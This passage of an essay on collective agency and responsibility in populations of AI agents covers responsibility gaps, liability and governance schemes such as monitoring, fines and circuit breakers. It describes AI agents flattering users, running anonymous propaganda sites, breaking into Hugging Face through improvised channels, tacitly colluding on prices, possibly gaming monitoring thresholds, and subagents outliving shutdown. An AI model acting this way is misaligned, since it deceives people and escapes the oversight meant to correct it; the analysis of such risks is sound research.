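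A population of AI systems can mislead people without any agent intending it, though this is a weaker form of deception. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps because birds left the best imitations alone, and no fly intended to fool a bird. Similarly, if customers keep the AI systems that flatter them and delete the ones that give bad news, false reassurance will spread even if nobody chose it. Davidson describes such a market in a more sympathetic version of the disempowerment argument. But we wouldn't expect these reassurances to form a coherent cover story, or to change when a new regulator starts asking different questions. Individual members of the population can still lie deliberately. In the fastest version of the production web, some of the automated organisations run anonymous news sites that turn public opinion in their favour.

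Planning ahead is the hardest behaviour to explain without an agent. Markets can appear to plan ahead, as when merchants store grain because they expect a bad harvest, but each merchant stores it to sell at a higher price. Competition can't easily lead some members of a group to make sacrifices for a later benefit to the whole group.

### Replacement and foresight

An ecosystem can be hard to correct because it replaces whatever we remove, or because it foresees our interference and counters it. Engineers make a similar distinction between feedback and feedforward control. A thermostat uses feedback when it turns on the heating after the room has cooled, while someone who has seen the weather forecast can turn it on beforehand. Critch's competitive pressure is a form of feedback, since it replaces what we remove only after we have removed it.

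Suppose a harmful service brings in $10 million a year and costs $6 million to provide. If a government shuts down the company that provides it, another will take its place to earn the $4 million annual profit. The government could close one company after another and conclude that it was fighting a determined enemy. But a $5 million annual tax on providing the service would make it unprofitable, so no company would want to provide it.

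A foresighted agent, by contrast, would learn about the tax while parliament was still debating it, and might hide the service, subsidise it from another business or threaten the minister. We should therefore look at what happens between a measure's announcement and its start. If nothing changes until the measure takes effect, replacement is probably the whole explanation.

If something does change, the foresight of individual members may still explain it. The company that provides the service would lobby against the tax to protect its own profits. To find foresight in the ecosystem as a whole, we would need to see members act in advance, at their own expense, to protect something that mainly benefits the others. This is rare among competitors because each would rather let someone else pay. A trade association can overcome this by collecting fees and deciding how to spend them, but it may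 then be a group agent with procedures like those List and Pettit describe.

A process without foresight can still be hard to stop. Bacteria can't foresee a new antibiotic, but those that happen to resist it survive and multiply, and doctors have lost the use of many drugs this way. An ecosystem of AI agents could adapt even faster, because its members can invent new methods instead of waiting for lucky mutations. A government can fight replacement by openly announcing its plan and changing the incentives, but announcing a plan against a foresighted agent could be a mistake, because the agent could prepare for it.

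### The trading market without an agent

Few accounts in the trading market finished in profit, and we can explain a good part of this without a misaligned agent. Fees make the accounts as a group poorer with every trade unless outsiders pay in more. Each user hoped to be among the winners, and each agent traded as its user had asked. The operator wanted to collect fees, but didn't need to want users to lose money.

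Some writers would still look for an agent here. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent* argues that a market stores its memory outside itself, in contracts and inventories, and changes direction when something blocks it. If a government caps the price of petrol, for instance, drivers queue for it instead of paying more. This describes well how markets adapt, but each driver in the queue only wants a full tank. List's conditions would require a state that represents what the market as a whole is aiming for, and we can explain the change of direction without one.

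Replacement would probably be common in the trading market. If the operator suspended the hundred most active accounts, others could make the same trades whenever the price was attractive. When the operator eliminated a token, users' agents could switch to the remaining ones. But the market ran for only 21 days, so competition had little time to change how the agents traded.

Foresight would be harder to identify. If the operator announced that trading in one token would stop tomorrow, many agents would sell it today. Each agent would only be trying to avoid holding a worthless token, but their combined sales would make the market seem to have anticipated the closure.

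A better experiment would threaten the market as a whole. The operator could announce that it will close the market next week unless total trading falls by half. If the whole market were one agent that wanted to survive, it would cut its trading. Separate agents would mostly keep trading, because each accounts for a tiny part of the total and would lose opportunities by holding back. But trading might also fall by half because the agents all ran on one model and reasoned alike. The operator could test this by making a second threat that required different agents to do different things, such as half selling while the other half waited.

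## Responsibility and correction when a collective does harm

If a company causes a disaster, people can sue it, fine it, demand an apology or argue with its directors until it changes its policy. They can't do any of this to a traffic jam, so they have to look for a reckless driver or a careless road planner, and sometimes there isn't one. If a population of AI systems does harm, whether the population is an agent therefore affects whom to blame, who should pay and what to change.

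### From intentional agents to responsible agents

A dog has goals and acts on them, but few people think it can be guilty of a crime. List proposes that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

1. **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and it responds appropriately to those judgements.
2. **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
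3. **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List thinks that well-organised companies can meet all three. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge the companies with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. In his view, how a company produces these replies doesn't matter, as long as the company as a whole responds to reasons.

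The software team with the sepsis task might meet the knowledge condition even if none of its coders does, because any of them could run the finished program and count the patients it misses. The team can also change the program, but it lacks a regular way to judge whether the result is acceptable and act on that judgement. The designated safety lead fills this role crudely, as a one-member ethics committee.

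### Responsibility gaps

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List uses the case to illustrate a *responsibility gap*, which he defines, following Johannes Himmelreich, by three conditions:

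1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. It can act, but nobody treats it as responsible.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for what it did.
3. A normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

List expects AI systems to create such gaps. People are responsible for what a system does only if they operated, authorised or designed it, and all of them might have been careful. One way to close the gap is to hold the company or the AI system itself responsible, but wanting to close it doesn't show that either is fit to be held responsible. We don't blame a hurricane for the damage it does just because nobody else is to blame.

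This definition is awkward for AI ecosystems. If a market is not an agent, a crash that nobody in particular caused doesn't create a responsibility gap, because the first condition isn't met. Each trading agent might be a minimal agent, but each made only a few trades, and a human who made the same trades wouldn't deserve blame for the crash. On this account, the crash is more like a flood than the ferry disaster, although its victims may have lost just as much.

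### Moral machines or liability transfer

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. One way to comply would be to build the system as a moral agent. A self-driving car, for example, might have to choose between hitting a child and damaging a parked car, and nobody can list every such situation in advance. Developers could program moral rules into the car, but these are very hard to write. They could also train it on thousands of examples, but its reliability would then be harder to verify.

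The backup is a *liability transfer*, where someone else answers for what the system does. List suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for any harm the system causes, even if they did nothing wrong. He wants to stop companies from handing risky decisions to an AI system and then escaping the consequences by saying "the algorithm did it".

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, rejects both options. The critic thinks requiring moral AI could deprive people of very useful tools. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, and a medical AI might do better without being a moral agent. Regulators could keep checking its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

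The critic's main objection to liability transfer is that it is unfair. A responsibility gap exists only because no person is fully responsible for the harm, so a law that makes someone pay for all of it assigns them more responsibility than they have. This is especially troubling when the harm is as large as a mistaken military strike. A company's directors control the company and agreed to take on legal responsibility for it, but nobody has that combination of control and agreed responsibility for a medical AI that keeps changing after a hospital buys it. The critic adds that making the developer's company pay is just ordinary corporate law, and that victims can be compensated without liability transfer, for example from a no-fault insurance fund.

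The objection to moral AI is convincing where regulators can measure a system's performance. The objection to strict liability is weaker, because a company can pay for harm without taking the blame for it. A company that profits from a risky product can include the cost of the expected damage in the product's price. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to prevent harm, which a compensation fund might not.

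Suppose a company's system causes $10 million of harm a year, and the company could prevent half of it by spending $2 million. Under strict liability, it would save $5 million in damages, so it would spend the money. If 100 companies paid equal shares into a no-fault fund, preventing the same harm would save this company only $50,000. Insurers could restore the incentive by charging more for riskier systems, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, but only if they could estimate the risk.

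List also mentions a proposal by one of his referees, based on the rule that employers answer for what their employees do at work. A court would ask whether the AI system acted unreasonably while serving its owner's purposes, and the system wouldn't need to be a moral agent. This would suit an AI team that belongs to one company, but it would help much less with an ecosystem in which every agent acted reasonably and the combined result was terrible.

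### Groups of people and AI systems

Many groups that include AI agents will also include people. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether such a group can be to blame for what it does. He starts with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk. Many of the people involved played small parts or worked under pressure, so their combined blame may seem too little for the harm done. Many philosophers would also blame the health service itself.

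Storrs-Fox holds that an organisation of people can understand moral matters because its members can. He accepts the argument that today's AI systems cannot understand them. A group of people and AI systems still has its human members' understanding, but it is to blame for an action only if it could have applied that understanding to the action. For the group to be to blame, then, people must play an appropriate role in bringing the action about, though he leaves open which roles would be enough.

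Suppose a hospital has an excellent ethics board, but AI agents buy its blood products and the board never hears about the purchases. On this view, the hospital may not be to blame for a dangerous purchase, but it could still be to blame for leaving the purchasing to AI agents, if people made that decision.

Storrs-Fox argues that the hospital's human staff may not form a group agent that can be blamed. The left-handed employees of a company don't have goals of their own as a group, and they wouldn't gain any if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. The only group agent may be the mixed group of humans and AI agents. He therefore thinks we often have reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, so that someone can answer for what they do.

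List's account is more open to a group of AI systems being responsible without any human members. The disagreement is partly about what counts as moral understanding. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face appeared to make a moral judgement and act on it, which is roughly what List's first condition requires. Someone who thinks moral understanding also requires feelings, or a grasp of what suffering is like, will not accept a single refusal as evidence of it.

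Putting a person in the right position may not help if they have no time to think. Someone who has to approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns that people in such jobs start to trust the system too much and approve requests by reflex. It recommends slipping known errors into the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would also be a good test of whether Storrs-Fox's condition is met, because reviewers who miss most of the planted errors are probably not applying much moral understanding to the real requests.

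### Can a collection of strangers be responsible?

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held discussed collectives that are not agents. In one of her examples, strangers in a subway carriage watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, and they obviously should. She thinks we can hold them responsible as a collection for doing nothing.

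Responsibility is harder to assign when people can't tell what to do. For example, passers-by might find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. Held argues that they may not be responsible for failing to choose the right method, but they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose one. On this view, a collection of individuals that is not an agent can have a duty to become one.

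Suppose the trading market grew until its crashes destroyed the savings of people who had never used it. Some users might want slower trading and others a limit on the size of trades, and no user could prevent a crash alone. On Held's view, the users might have a duty to set up a body with the authority to decide. That body would be a group agent that governs the market, and it could keep records, make promises and be sued.

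The owners of 3,505 trading accounts may have no way of contacting each other, unlike passengers in a carriage, who can at least see each other. It seems unfair to blame people for not organising if they had no realistic chance of doing so. The duty therefore falls more heavily on the market's operator, which was already organised, wrote the rules and collected a fee on every trade.

We should also be careful about who does the organising. If the trading agents themselves agreed on how to keep prices stable, they might be forming a cartel.

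### Blaming the group can protect the people behind it

If a group can take the blame for harm, its managers and owners have a reason to shift blame onto it. They could run a dangerous AI team through a company with hardly any money, which could then accept full responsibility and go bankrupt. List would require powerful organisations to hold enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they do. He also holds that the people who acted for a group, authorised it or designed it remain responsible alongside it. In the trading market, these people would include the operator that chose the fees and any user who told an agent to take reckless risks.

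People may also call a harm "collective" because nobody kept proper records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three reasons why investigators may fail to trace a harm to one agent. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Only in the third case must investigators attribute the harm to all the agents together, and even then they are making a claim about causes, which doesn't make the agents a group agent. An operator that deletes its logs shouldn't benefit from the resulting confusion. The same report suggests deciding in advance which people will answer for each part of a system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

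### What can people change?

| Case | Who could answer for harm | What people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Software team | The company that runs it | Its goals, procedures and division of authority |
| Trading market | The operator, and users and developers for their own parts | Fees, limits and delays, or individual agents |
| Separate copies | The developer, and users for their instructions | The shared model |

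A group agent's goals may be stored in its rules and records, so replacing its members may not change those goals. If a software team's log records that cost matters more than detection, nine new agents that read the log may continue the old policy. The client would have to change the log, or the procedure that produced it. Stopping a team can also be hard, because agents that a manager has started may keep running after the manager shuts down. The Australian report therefore recommends passing shutdown orders on to every subagent and giving each a time limit.

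An ecosystem has no central log or policy to correct. People can change its members one at a time or change the rules under which the members interact.

### A market with safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for large networks of AI agents, partly in case a patchwork AGI emerges from one:

- **Market design** sets the rules and prices under which agents interact.
- **Baseline safety** requires each agent to meet minimum standards before it can enter the market.
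- **Monitoring and oversight** look for new dangers, including groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable.
- **Regulation** adds legal liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power.

The market would be separate from the open internet, with guarded channels between them. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee for making it slower and less accurate for everyone else.

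The proposal works whether or not the network is an agent. Fees and circuit breakers suit a market without goals, while the plan for collective liability draws on corporate law, which treats a firm as a single legal person. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see messages and payments more easily than they can inspect a model's internal reasoning. This advantage depends on the agents using the official channels, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face improvised their own.

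Nobody has tested the whole framework, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of its parts still need development. They also recognise that whoever controls the safeguards could misuse them, and so could a patchwork AGI that took them over.

### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for changing the rules. Its *governance graph* is a public diagram of the legal positions an agent can occupy and the events that move it between them. An agent might go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could earn its way back. One program watches for violations and another imposes the penalties. If *u*(*a*) is what an agent gains from action *a* and *S*(*a*) is the penalty, its new payoff is *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*).

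The proposal doesn't assume that the population is an agent, and it allows the members to have any goals. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this makes checking much easier. With 3,505 agents, there are about 6.1 million pairs that might behave badly together, but only one set of rules to verify.

This is too optimistic in two ways. First, a fine deters only agents that care about losing money or about something money can buy. An agent with another goal might decide the fine is worth paying, and only suspension would stop it. Second, the proof covers only an agent that breaks the rules alone. Suppose an agent gains $100 by breaking a rule alone, but two agents that break it together gain $500 each. A $200 fine that is sure to be imposed prevents the first violation but not the second.

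A companion paper with the same main title corrects for this. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compare the penalty with the profit from collusion. If *p* is the chance that colluding leads to penalties, *S* the expected loss when it does, and Δπ the extra profit per round, they consider the penalties sufficient when

*pS* ≥ Δπ

If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and leads to penalties a quarter of the time, the expected loss must be at least $4,000.

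They tested the approach in simulated markets with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm and decided every round how much of each product to make. The more the firms made in total, the lower the price. The firms could not talk, but they could each learn to concentrate on one product and leave the other to the rival. The researchers rated this division of the market from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), using the outcome of ordinary competition as the baseline. They ran 90 simulations under each set of rules, with three models and all three pairings of them:

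| Rules | Average rating | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion for every model and pairing. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

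This is good evidence that enforcement works better than a written rule in a small market, but weaker evidence that customers would be better off. The monitoring program looked for concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to rate collusion, so firms might have learned to avoid these signs while still restricting supply. Profits fell by about 16%, but fines could explain part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, and a fined firm can't earn relief while this figure is above 0.65. Two firms with 75% and 25% of sales score 0.625, so they would pass that part of the check.

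Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the thresholds secret for this reason. But secret rules are harder for outsiders to audit, and an agent can't adjust its behaviour to a penalty it doesn't know about. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but not the exact triggers for an investigation. Nobody has yet tested any of these versions on thousands of agents, where it would also be much harder to tell which agents had moved a price.

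### Who has the power to act?

The Australian report starts from who has authority over the agents. It distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Who can act |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body or platform for what passes between them |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority, so organisations depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure |

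The software team belongs in the first row. A marketplace such as the trading market would belong in the second row, as long as its participants accept the operator's rules.

The report's example of price collusion shows why the distinction matters. Several sellers use AI agents that learn, without exchanging messages, to raise prices together because cutting them starts price wars. The sellers profit from the collusion and have little reason to look for it, so the marketplace has to require monitoring, watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. Something similar may already have happened with simpler software. The report cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36% after they adopted pricing algorithms.

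In the paper, words such as "colluding" only describe behaviour and don't attribute intentions or moral agency to AI systems. The paper also calls an AI "not sanctionable", which seems to conflict with fining AI agents. But a fine can change what a program does without punishing it in any moral sense, much as a higher road toll changes the route that navigation software recommends. The company that owns the agent loses real money, and people can hold the company responsible.

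*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers possible controls for organisations to choose from. It draws on existing research and conversations with companies, but includes no experiment testing whether the controls work together. It is least reassuring about the open internet, where an organisation can protect its own agents but has no authority to correct the rest. Governments could create that authority, which would apply Held's duty to organise on a much larger scale.
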